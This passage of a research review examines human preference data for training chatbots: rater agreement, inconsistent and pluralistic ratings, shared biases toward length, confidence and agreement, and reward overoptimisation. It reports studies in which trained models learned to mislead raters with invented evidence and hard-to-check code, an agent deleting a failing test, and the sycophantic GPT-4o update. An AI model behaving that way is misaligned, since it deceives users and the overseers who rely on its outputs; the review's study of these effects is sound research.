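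The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs that didn't improve, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked the answer much less often when there was a critic. Five pairs are too few to show whether one of these conditions, both, or general ability made the difference. Removing the later rounds of debate made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided nearly all the benefit.

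These judges were AI models, and people may behave differently, but the results fit the human experiments fairly well. Critiques and quotations helped when they pointed to something the judge could check, such as a line of code or a sentence in a story. In the story experiments, both sides could write a convincing argument, so being persuaded didn't help a worker find the right answer.

### People with tools, people without, and AI alone

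More recently, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured whether help for raters improves the reward model. Skywork AI, a Chinese company, collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and used people and language models to check them. To compare ways of checking, the researchers started with a reward model trained on a small filtered dataset and added more pairs. Checking the pairs with AI alone raised the model's average score across several benchmarks by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human checking raised it by 2.3. When the AI was shown similar pairs that people had already judged, the gain was 0.9 points larger than with AI alone.

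The human raters here had a lot of help. They could use search engines and AI assistants, and had to use a search engine when checking facts. They checked code by having a language model run it. They still made the final decision, and weren't allowed to leave the judgement entirely to an AI. Mercor's contractors, by contrast, can't use language models at all.

A second test compared different amounts of help:

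| What raters received | Gain in average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 0.4 |
| The same, plus AI-written notes on the task and what to look for | 1.1 |
| The full procedure, including search engines and AI assistants | 3.2 |

Each group of judgements covered a different set of pairs. Before the test, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain from unaided raters is too small to be convincing. The gain from the full procedure is much larger than 0.6 points. However, the procedure also included detailed instructions, and the test didn't separate the effect of search from that of the AI assistants.

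The result therefore favours people with tools over both unaided people and AI alone, at least with the models Skywork used in 2025. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their AI judges may not have been good enough. Better models could reduce the advantage of human checking, but they could also make the raters' assistants more useful.

### Over-reliance

Help can make raters more accurate on average and still make their errors more damaging. If five unaided raters each choose the better answer 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority verdict is right 84% of the time. If all five instead always follow an assistant that is right 80% of the time, each rater is more accurate than before, but the majority is right only 80% of the time because they all make the same mistakes.

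Agreement between raters would be a misleading measure of accuracy here. Two of the unaided raters would agree on 58% of pairs, while two who followed the assistant would agree on all of them, so a developer who judged the data by agreement would think it had become almost perfect. Reward models trained on that data would also learn the assistant's mistakes.

Real raters don't follow their assistants this closely. Contractors using CriticGPT rejected many of its comments. In Saunders and colleagues' experiment, raters edited only 15% of the AI critiques they used, but they could leave out any they disagreed with. The share of valid criticisms stayed about the same. Still, when AI critiques sped up comparisons without clearly making them more accurate, raters may have replaced some of their own checking with the model's opinion.

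In 7% of cases, raters had said beforehand that a reply would need evidence, but Sparrow gave none. In about half of these, they decided after reading the reply that evidence wouldn't have been useful. They may have been right, for instance if Sparrow had declined to answer, or they may simply have been deferring to the chatbot.

The best way to measure over-reliance would be to give raters false critiques of answers known to be good and count how often they marked those answers down. Having raters record a verdict before they saw any critique would also help. That takes longer, but it would show whether the critique corrected a mistake or introduced one.

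### Four people and one dialogue

Even the people who wrote Sparrow's rules needed help applying them. In one conversation, a user asked Sparrow for help finding a boyfriend, then said they wanted someone kind and caring, "like you". Sparrow replied that it couldn't feel love and was clearly not male, while the user was looking for a man.

When one of the authors asked colleagues whether this was a good reply, a second objected that Sparrow had assumed the user was a woman. A third pointed out that it had only assumed the user wanted a boyfriend, which was what the user had asked for. The second author reread the exchange and agreed. Then a fourth noticed a problem in the same sentence that the third had missed. "Not a male" could suggest that Sparrow was female, when it should have made clear that it had no gender.

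Glaese and colleagues think that subtle cases need this kind of discussion, and that capable chatbots could eventually provide the corrections. In their example, which they edited from a workplace chat, it took four people to judge one short conversation. An AI could make this take much less human effort, but the second author changed their mind because they could easily check the correction against the text. If a chatbot had raised a point about tenancy law instead, the rater would also have needed a source.

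## How consistent are raters, and what does their disagreement mean?

The four colleagues who discussed Sparrow's reply about the boyfriend settled their differences by talking, but raters usually work alone. Two raters often prefer different replies to the same prompt. One of them may have made a mistake, they may want different things from a chatbot, or they may have no real opinion and pick a reply because the form requires a choice. The training data doesn't distinguish between these causes.

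### How often two raters agree

In Sparrow's final tests, raters chose the best of three replies. Two raters made the same choice 67% of the time, excluding ties, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.44. Glaese and colleagues call this agreement fairly low. Every rater had done practice tasks with explained answers, and the team used data only from those who scored at least 75% on its comprehension checks.

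An agreement rate means little without the number of options, since two people who guess at random will agree half the time on two replies but only a quarter of the time on four. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with each other about 60% of the time when they picked the best of four texts, which is about as good as 73% on a choice between two. Their hired raters matched them less often, 38% of the time for positive style and 46% for summaries. Bai and colleagues reported in 2022 that Anthropic's researchers and raters agreed on only about 63% of pairs. *TaP* (2025), which describes a way to generate preference data automatically, reports agreement of almost 80% between people who compared two models' answers to 300 prompts.

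| Who agreed, and on what | Options | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, among themselves, best text | 4 | 60% | 0.47 |
| Raters for Stiennon and colleagues, better summary | 2 | 72% | 0.44 |
| Training raters for Ouyang and colleagues, better answer | 2 | 73% | 0.45 |
| New raters for Ouyang and colleagues, better answer | 2 | 77% | 0.55 |
| Researchers and raters for Bai and colleagues, better reply | 2 | 63% | 0.26 |
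| Raters for Glaese and colleagues, best reply | 3 | 67% | 0.44 |
| People in *TaP*, better answer | 2 | almost 80% | about 0.60 |

Except for Sparrow's published alpha, the values in the last column are based on the assumption that raters were equally likely to pick each option. Under that assumption, four of the early results are almost identical.

Selecting raters who think alike could raise these figures. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that the InstructGPT team chose its training raters partly for their agreement with the researchers. But the new raters, who took no screening test, agreed with each other slightly more often than the training raters did.

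Forcing people to pick a winner can make them seem to disagree more than they do. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) had people compare research ideas and allowed them to call a tie. Two people gave the same verdict 44% of the time, but they picked opposite winners in 10% of cases. In the other 46%, one saw a tie and the other saw a winner. Without the option of a tie, the two people would have picked opposite winners in some of these cases too.

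### The case for averaging

Low agreement doesn't necessarily make the data useless. Suppose that each pair of replies has a stable answer, that each rater finds it with probability p, and that raters make their errors independently. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If they agree 73% of the time, p is 0.84. A majority of three is right when all three raters are right or exactly two are:

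p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.93

Raters who contradict each other on more than a quarter of pairs could still produce labels that are 93% correct if three of them vote on each pair, or 97% correct if five do. Fitting a reward model to thousands of similar comparisons has much the same effect as voting, but neither method corrects errors that most raters share.

Stiennon and colleagues tested majority voting on some of their training data. A single rater agreed with a researcher 72% of the time, and the majority vote of three raters agreed 77% of the time. The calculation above predicts 78% for three raters. Even a perfect majority would agree with a researcher only 83% of the time, because the researcher also makes mistakes.

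Two raters would also agree 73% of the time if everyone saw the same winner in 46% of pairs and guessed in the other 54%, since they would agree on all of the first group and half of the second. But a majority of three would then be no more reliable than one rater, because the pairs on which people guess have no stable answer. If Stiennon's raters had worked like this, the majority verdict would have stayed at 72%. The rise to 77% suggests that they mostly shared a standard and applied it imperfectly.

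The researchers' own judgements support the same conclusion. They agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest, but about 95% of the time when they discussed the comparisons. Discussion presumably revealed some oversights, though one researcher may also have persuaded another to change their judgement. These results are for summaries, which raters can check against a source text, but many requests to chatbots involve no such text.

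### Ratings with no opinion behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should find out whether a rating expresses a preference before deciding how to combine it with others. They draw on 60 years of research into surveys and decision-making. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who were asked the same political question months apart often gave barely related answers. Many apparently had no opinion and answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Later work found that adding an "I don't know" option to a survey changes the results dramatically.

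The paper sorts ratings into four categories. The examples below come from PRISM, a dataset of conversations in which participants scored chatbots' answers out of 100. In each example, one person scored the same answer more than once.

| Category | What the rater is doing | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | Answering only because the task requires it | Scores of 10, 50 and 100 for "Hi there! How can I help you today?" | Exclude it or give it less weight |
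| Opinion built on the spot | Judging by whatever comes to mind at the time | Scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer on whether Kanye is a good role model | Improve the question and interpret the rating cautiously |
| Faulty measurement | Misreading the answer or misunderstanding the task | Scores of 47 and 1 for an answer that only repeated the prompt | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | Expressing a real attitude, which may still be unsettled | Scores of 63 and 85 for agreeing with a user's view of people who lead insurrections | Use it for training |

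A rater could find the neutral answer about Kanye balanced on one occasion and evasive on another. Both reactions are reasonable, so the rating contains some information, but it may change with the wording of the question or the order of the answers. Measurement is also faulty when raters understand a word differently. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can be consistent and still disagree. Asking them the same question again won't reveal the problem, but asking what they took the word to mean might.

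### How inconsistent were the ratings?

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two datasets. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) covers 1,500 people and links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it. For *PluriHarms* (2026), Li, Mire and colleagues had 100 people rate how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri's team paired similar items scored by the same person and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (19.9%) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (35.7%) were inconsistent.

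Both rates probably exaggerate the problem. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM contained identical answers. In the rest, the answers differed, so people may have had good reasons to score them differently. PRISM's participants also scored several answers at a time, so the score for a greeting may have depended on what appeared beside it. The rate also depends on how the researchers select pairs. In an appendix to the paper, the rate is about 55% for a much larger set of similar pairs from PRISM.

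The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. In four of these pairs, the researchers considered one prompt more harmful than the other. In one of the four, the first prompt asked how a school records grades, and the second asked what personal details it keeps on its pupils. About 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" differences were in the direction the researchers expected, so those are better evidence of careful rating than of confusion.

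The other three pairs are more convincing, because the prompts in each pair are essentially the same request in different words. People's scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of these cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Wording mattered much less for harmless prompts. Only 5% of people gave very different scores to two questions about the education of executives at Goldman Sachs, compared with 24% for the reactor prompts.

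To classify the causes, the team examined 44 cases in PRISM where a rater gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same answer from the same model. They attributed 25 to having no real opinion, 14 to opinions built on the spot, four to faulty measurement and one to a genuine but unsettled preference. They classified the cases by hand, partly by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content, so it's unsurprising that all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar remarks ended up in the first category. Because the team selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, these cases don't show how common each cause is among ratings in general.

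### Does removing inconsistent raters change the labels?

The paper claims that leaving out inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. To test this, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and counted the prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. They then did the same with only the more consistent half of the raters, and again with only the less consistent half.

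According to the appendix, 17 verdicts (11% of the 150 prompts) changed with the more consistent half of the raters, and 11 changed with the less consistent half. The published figure seems to be the sum of the two, since 28 out of 150 is almost exactly 18.6%. Some verdicts would also have changed by chance, because any two groups of five raters can disagree about a borderline prompt.

The measure of inconsistency is open to question too. Li and colleagues divided the variation in each rater's scores within a theme, such as privacy, by the variation in random selections of the same rater's scores. A rater who gives every privacy prompt a similar score gets a low ratio and counts as consistent, while one who judges each prompt by its severity, whatever its theme, gets a ratio near 1 and counts as inconsistent. But the researchers deliberately wrote prompts that ranged from harmless to clearly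 harmful, so a careful rater should give them different scores.

This could also explain why the "inconsistent" raters judged the prompts an average of 13 points less harmful. They may have given low scores to the milder prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues instead take the gap as evidence that unstable ratings make a dataset more permissive. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering out such raters produces a better reward model.

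### Objections and replies

A simpler explanation for the inconsistency is that some raters weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues argue against this because the inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, and because it varies with the wording and type of content. The first point has some force, but the second is weaker because a bored rater is most likely to stop paying attention when rating a greeting, and greetings are where the team found the largest group of inconsistent scores.

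Defenders of current practice can also argue that errors average out, or that a better statistical model could account for unreliable raters and difficult prompts. The authors reply that the four categories need different remedies. If a rater has no opinion, more votes won't uncover one, and if the question is confusing, the developer needs to rewrite it. This is a good reason to check which kind of error is present, but it doesn't show that averaging fails in ordinary use. The authors accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

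Checking would be fairly cheap. In one of the paper's examples, five people each rate 2,000 items at 50 cents per rating, for a total of $5,000. Repeating 5% of the items would add 500 ratings and cost $250. Each rater would see 100 items twice, well above the 15 to 20 that the authors consider necessary for a reliable estimate. Each repeat needs to come long enough after the first rating that the rater doesn't remember it.

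Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the problem will not fade as developers rely more on rewards that a program can verify, because human judgements remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation. These uses involve many of the questions on which the researchers expect opinions to be least stable.

### Do people make the same choice twice?

The PRISM and PluriHarms analyses use scores, but reward models mostly learn from choices between replies. A rater whose scores all drift upwards during an afternoon may still prefer the same replies. The best recent test of repeated choices is the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where people preferred the same reply again in 68% of comparisons, counting strong and slight preferences together.

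The 68% rate at which these people repeated their own choices could mean that they had stable preferences and made independent mistakes, with each choice matching the stable preference 80% of the time. It could also mean that they had firm preferences in 36% of the comparisons and guessed in the rest. Asking people to make each choice two or three times can't distinguish between these explanations, because both predict the same results. With four times, the predictions differ slightly, with all four choices matching in 41% of cases under the first explanation and 44% under the second.

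The true rate of reversals may be lower than 32%, because participants could also answer "about the same" the second time. But they were judging replies to their own questions. Raters who judge strangers' questions have less reason to hold a firm opinion, so they may reverse themselves more often.

### When neither rater is wrong

Asking raters the same question twice can help separate error from differences in taste or values. If two raters disagree but each makes the same choice again a week later, carelessness probably isn't the reason. They may have understood the instructions differently or want different things.

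*Diverging Preferences* (2024) classifies the causes of disagreement between raters, based on 100 examples from each of two datasets. Raters tend to prefer longer answers, but individuals often differ in how much detail they want. They also disagree about formatting, about requests where the choice is a matter of taste, and about whether a chatbot should have refused. Even when both replies are refusals, one rater may prefer a short apology and another an explanation. Training would not make these raters agree unless the developer told them which style to prefer.

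Raters sometimes have to reject one of two answers even though they find both acceptable. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which included Sabah and Sarawak, was formed in 1963. In the study, 20 Malaysians judged three answers to each of 107 prompts on local topics, with three people independently marking each answer as acceptable or unacceptable. For 85 prompts, or 79%, a majority accepted more than one answer.

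A system that keeps only the winner would discard the other acceptable answers. But the 79% figure doesn't show that the disagreements were cultural. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers. If they had accepted answers at random, a majority would have accepted more than one answer for about 80% of prompts, almost exactly the observed share. The participants' written reasons are better evidence, since some participants defended the discarded answers on local, practical or cultural grounds. The study also shows that picking a single winner can make answers most participants accepted look like a minority preference. Answer C won only 14 prompts when the researchers picked a single winner, although a majority had accepted it for 73.

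### Who the raters are

If disagreements reflect what people value, the choice of raters affects what a chatbot learns. Sparrow's raters all lived in the United Kingdom, spoke English as their first language and had at least an undergraduate degree. These requirements probably helped them understand the task, but they exclude most of the people who might use an English-speaking chatbot. About 81% of the raters were white and 12% were 55 or older. The team could measure how well the raters agreed with each other, but not how people outside this group would have voted.

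Few datasets make it possible to study such differences. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, compare three:

| | Anthropic's 2022 dataset | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Separate records for each rater | No | Yes | Yes |
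| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

PRISM includes samples that match the British and American populations, and its developers gave participants no guidelines on what makes a good answer. But only one person judged each prompt, so we can't tell from the dataset how two people would differ over the same answers. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, collected Community Alignment partly to fill that gap. Its raters come from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and they explained 44% of their choices in writing.

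Recruiting a wider range of raters isn't enough if the answers they compare are all similar. Zhang's team surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries and offered them answers expressing different values. In every country, some people preferred answers based on religion and tradition while others preferred secular ones. People also differed over whether to emphasise personal freedom or security. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. In English, the models nearly always favoured secular values and personal freedom, matching the preferences of only 41% of people.

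Raters can't choose an answer that no model has written. In one study, when a model wrote four answers independently, only 15% of the sets, on average, included a traditional one. Asking a single model for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised the share to 60%. The researchers also trained chatbots to favour particular values, using an AI judge both to make the choices and to assess the results. Chatbots trained on ordinary sets of answers beat the originals only about half the time, no better than chance, while those trained on the more varied sets won about 70–90% of the time.

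### What a single reward does to minorities

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who says they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If 70% of raters prefer the secular reply and 30% the religious one, the Bradley–Terry formula puts the secular reply ahead by ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 points.

The effect of this split on the trained policy depends on β, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the two replies were equally likely at first and β is 1, the fully trained policy will produce the secular reply over the religious one by 70 to 30, matching the raters' split. If β is 0.1, the secular reply becomes about 4,800 times as likely as the religious one. Users will then hardly ever see the reply that 30% of the raters preferred, even though no rater made a mistake.

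Collecting more votes would only measure the 70% more precisely. Taking the majority of three raters before training would reduce the religious reply's wins from 30% to 22%. But outvoting the minority helps when the minority is wrong. If 30% of raters preferred reply A because they believed its false claim about late fees, the developer would want the chatbot to stop making that claim. The formula is the same in both cases, so someone has to decide which disagreements are errors.

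Conflicting preferences can also harm the reward model. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu and colleagues found that mixing pairs with opposite preferences tended to make reward models rely on superficial features such as text format. If half the raters prefer detail and half prefer brevity, the model can't learn a consistent preference for either, but a feature such as bullet points may still happen to match the labels. The team avoided this by recording what kind of preference each pair represented.

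Another option is to predict each person's judgements separately. Li and colleagues found that safety models predicted harm ratings better when they adapted to individual raters. Knowing a rater's background was much less useful. The demographic and psychological traits the team measured explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% counting combinations of traits, while features of the prompts explained 27%. Most of the variation in this dataset was between prompts, which limits how much any trait could explain, but the result still suggests that balancing a group of raters by age or politics captures only some of their differences. To personalise a chatbot, a developer would need many judgements from the same person, and would first have to check that the person answers repeated questions the same way.

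## Which errors do raters share, and how does training exploit them?

Asking raters the same question twice shows who contradicts themselves, but it can't expose a mistake that nearly everyone makes every time. Raters who share an error agree with each other and repeat their choices, so nothing in the data distinguishes the error from a genuine preference.

Suppose a chatbot writes 16 answers to one prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest rating. The answers' true quality has a standard deviation of 1, and so does the error in their ratings, which is independent of quality. The rating is the sum of the two, so its standard deviation is √2, or 1.41. The best of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's rating is on average 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.5 units above the mean. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) show in *Scaling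 Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that quality and error each contribute to such a gain in proportion to their variance. Here the variances are equal, so 1.25 units are real quality and 1.25 are error.

If four raters make independent errors, averaging their ratings cuts the variance of the error to a quarter. The winner is then actually 1.58 units better, and error adds only 0.40. If all four make the same error, their average is no more accurate than one rating, and half of the apparent gain is still error. Reinforcement learning then makes whatever features inflated the ratings more common in all the policy's answers.

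### Longer answers

Raters tend to prefer longer answers, so chatbots trained on their choices become wordy. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning against a reward model doubled the average length of answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on one benchmark. When the researchers rescaled the reward to account for length, the benchmark score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8, and the average answer grew by only seven tokens.

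### Confident answers

A confident tone makes factual errors harder to notice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models summarise news articles, describe products and write how-to guides. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound authoritative or cautious, or to use complex or simple language. One group of crowdworkers scored the answers from 1 to 5, a second marked specific errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the answers were. The groups supplied about 7,200 annotations of 1,500 answers, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves to estimate the true error rates.

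The crowdworkers missed some factual errors that the researchers found, and they missed more in assertive answers. They also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, but good answers may simply sound more assertive, so the correlation alone doesn't show that tone raised the scores. The comparison of error rates is stronger evidence, though it relies on the judgments of researchers who already suspected the bias.

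An earlier part of the study suggests why raters make this mistake. The researchers sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer to a different prompt, and over 97% of the time the crowdworkers correctly rated it below the other answer. But they also marked these misplaced answers as factually wrong more often, although answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a first impression that influences every later judgement. If so, asking about tone and accuracy separately won't completely stop a rater's opinion of one from affecting their rating of the other.

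In the same study, Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers received the same quality scores. This fits the idea that training exploits the bias, but a single model is weak evidence.

### Answers that agree with the user

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or less assertive. A statistical model using only these features predicted 71.3% of raters' choices on held-out pairs, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the most influential features,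 but raters also favoured truthful replies.

With a weak drift penalty, training can greatly magnify an effect of six percentage points. A reply whose chance of winning rises from 50% to 56% gains 0.24 points of reward. Full training then multiplies its likelihood relative to the other reply by 1.3 if the penalty's weight, β, is 1, and by 11 if β is 0.1. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove more generally in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that the harm from errors in the reward grows exponentially as the errors get larger or the penalty gets weaker.

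Sharma and colleagues also compared three replies to a user who stated one of 266 misconceptions: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a convincing reply that agreed with the user. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply higher than the bare correction 95% of the time. For the most difficult misconceptions, it scored the agreeing reply higher than even the explained correction 45% of the time. Human raters, who couldn't look anything up, usually chose the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

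The agreeable replies persuaded these raters rather than flattering them, since the raters didn't hold the false beliefs themselves. The researchers made the test deliberately hard by using a reward model to pick each agreeable reply from 4,096 attempts.

Stronger optimisation didn't always increase sycophancy. Using Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies reduced some forms of it. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise work the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes, but it had already done both before this stage, so raters' preferences are only part of the explanation.

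More recently, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated agreement that a user deserves from agreement that they don't. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, they used an AI judge to grade replies in three sets of human preferences: the Anthropic data; Community Alignment, Meta's dataset from five countries; and Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare models using their own prompts. The table shows how often the preferred reply was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

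| | Anthropic's 2022 dataset | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| The user is right about a fact | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| The user is wrong on a moral or personal matter | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is modest. When two replies in the Anthropic data differed in how much they agreed with the user, raters chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time, close to the earlier estimate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that much of the preference is reasonable, because it is often strongest where the user deserves agreement. Chatbot Arena is a worrying exception, because its voters rewarded agreement most when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter.

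The researchers suggest that people judge differently depending on their role. Chatbot Arena's voters judge replies to their own messages, while Anthropic's crowdworkers chose between replies as if they had written the requests. But the datasets also contain different prompts and replies, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the role. Even if raters favor agreement only when the user is right, a reward model trained on many such cases may learn to reward agreement in general.

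### What people expect of the model

People can also form an opinion of a chatbot before they see any of its answers. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six GPT and Claude models. An introductory page described the model accurately to a third of them, as a stronger model to another third and as a weaker one to the rest. They all then worked with the model to recreate an image, write a message applying for a sales job and invent funny acronyms.

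Before using the model, people who had read a flattering description of it rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who had read an unflattering one. Using the model narrowed this gap but didn't close it. GPT-5's scores for the quality of the finished work depended on which model people had actually used, not on the description they had read.

Changes in people's impressions were unrelated to how well they had done the tasks, but closely related to whether they felt the model had met their expectations and whether they had grown more confident in working with it. The last two relationships are not that surprising, because each person reported all of these feelings in a single session, and someone who enjoyed it would probably give higher answers throughout.

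The participants formed a general impression of a named model, whereas paid raters usually compare individual replies. Developers can largely avoid this bias by hiding which model wrote each reply. They can't do that with feedback from customers, who know what product they are using and have probably read about it.

### What raters can't see

Raters also share an error when they all lack the same information. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people trained a robotic hand to grasp an object but judged its attempts from flat images. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because in the images this looked the same as reaching for it. More raters wouldn't have helped, since none of them could see depth.

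Casper and colleagues point out that limited time or attention can have the same effect as missing information. For example, a rater who reads only an AI agent's final report may not notice that the agent deleted a failing test.

### Learning to convince raters

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training can make a model more persuasive without making it more accurate. They chose two tasks with known answers. In the first, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, picked one of two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a problem, and an average of 34 automatic tests determined whether the program was correct.

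For the reading task, the researchers trained one model with a reward model based on people's judgements of such arguments, and another with a reward model based on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. A pilot study had shown that people usually checked programs with a few simple tests of their own. The test-based reward correlated at 0.59 with raters' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between two raters.

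The team then recruited 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and ten students who could program in Python. Raters had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct verdicts. They could consult the passage and run the programs. For each task, the researchers compared answers to 250 questions from before and after training, without telling raters which were which.

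| | Reading, reward from judgements of arguments | Reading, reward from general preferences | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the share of answers that raters approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' verdicts that were wrong, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

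True accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from a different mix of questions. In the first column, raters ended up wrong more than half the time.

Raters put in no less effort after the model was trained. They still used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540 before. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setting, made more errors on the trained model's answers, so the effect was widespread.

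Training had changed the answers in ways that suited how raters checked them. The original reading model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, while the trained models argued consistently and invented more plausible evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so raters relied on running tests, and its wrong programs could pass every test they wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

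As a check, the researchers also trained models with rewards based on whether answers were actually correct. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled raters far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The experiment probably overstates how often this happens in careful rating work. At 240 words a minute, the passage alone takes about 16 minutes to read, five times the limit, so raters mostly had to judge the argument. The programming reward strongly encouraged the model to pass simple tests and ignore the rest. Both models were small, at seven billion parameters. But the general reward came from a widely used source of human preferences, and many of the time limits described earlier are at least as strict. Wen and colleagues add that a developer who checks a few answers by hand may not notice the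 problem, because the answers can mislead the developer too.

### When more training makes answers worse

Reward models also make mistakes even when raters don't. To measure over-optimisation, Gao and colleagues needed far more judgements than they could buy, so they used a reward model from InstructGPT in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised a chatbot against the smaller models' scores. As optimisation continued, the InstructGPT model's score rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

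When the developer picks the best of n answers, the true score follows a simple formula:

true score = d × (a − b × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b depend on the reward model. The divergence for the best of n answers is ln(n) − (n − 1)/n. If a is 1 and b is 0.2, picking the best of 16 answers gives a true score 0.99 above the starting level. The score peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers and falls to 1.16 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues developed the formula using up to 1,000 answers, then found it predicted results well for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning follows a similar curve, with the logarithm of d replacing the second d in the formula.

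The 16-answer example at the start of this section can't produce such a decline, because picking from more answers in that example always improves true quality, though more slowly than it raises the ratings. A decline means that some of the highest-scoring answers are bad, which can happen when training leads the chatbot to write kinds of text that the reward model scores very inaccurately.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models predicted little better than chance. The researchers found no equally simple formula for the effect of extra data, a gap that *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* also notes. Such a formula would help people decide how many judgements to buy. A drift penalty had only the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their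 settings.

The experiment had no human errors because its labels came from one perfectly consistent model. Raters' shared errors would add to the decline. Developers who use real raters also have no true score they can use to tell when the decline begins.

Removing the separate reward model doesn't solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that quality, as judged by GPT-4, similarly rose and then fell with methods that train the chatbot directly on preferences. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

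### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, an update to ChatGPT showed how such errors can get through a company's tests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version of GPT-4o flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI released it on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and the company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

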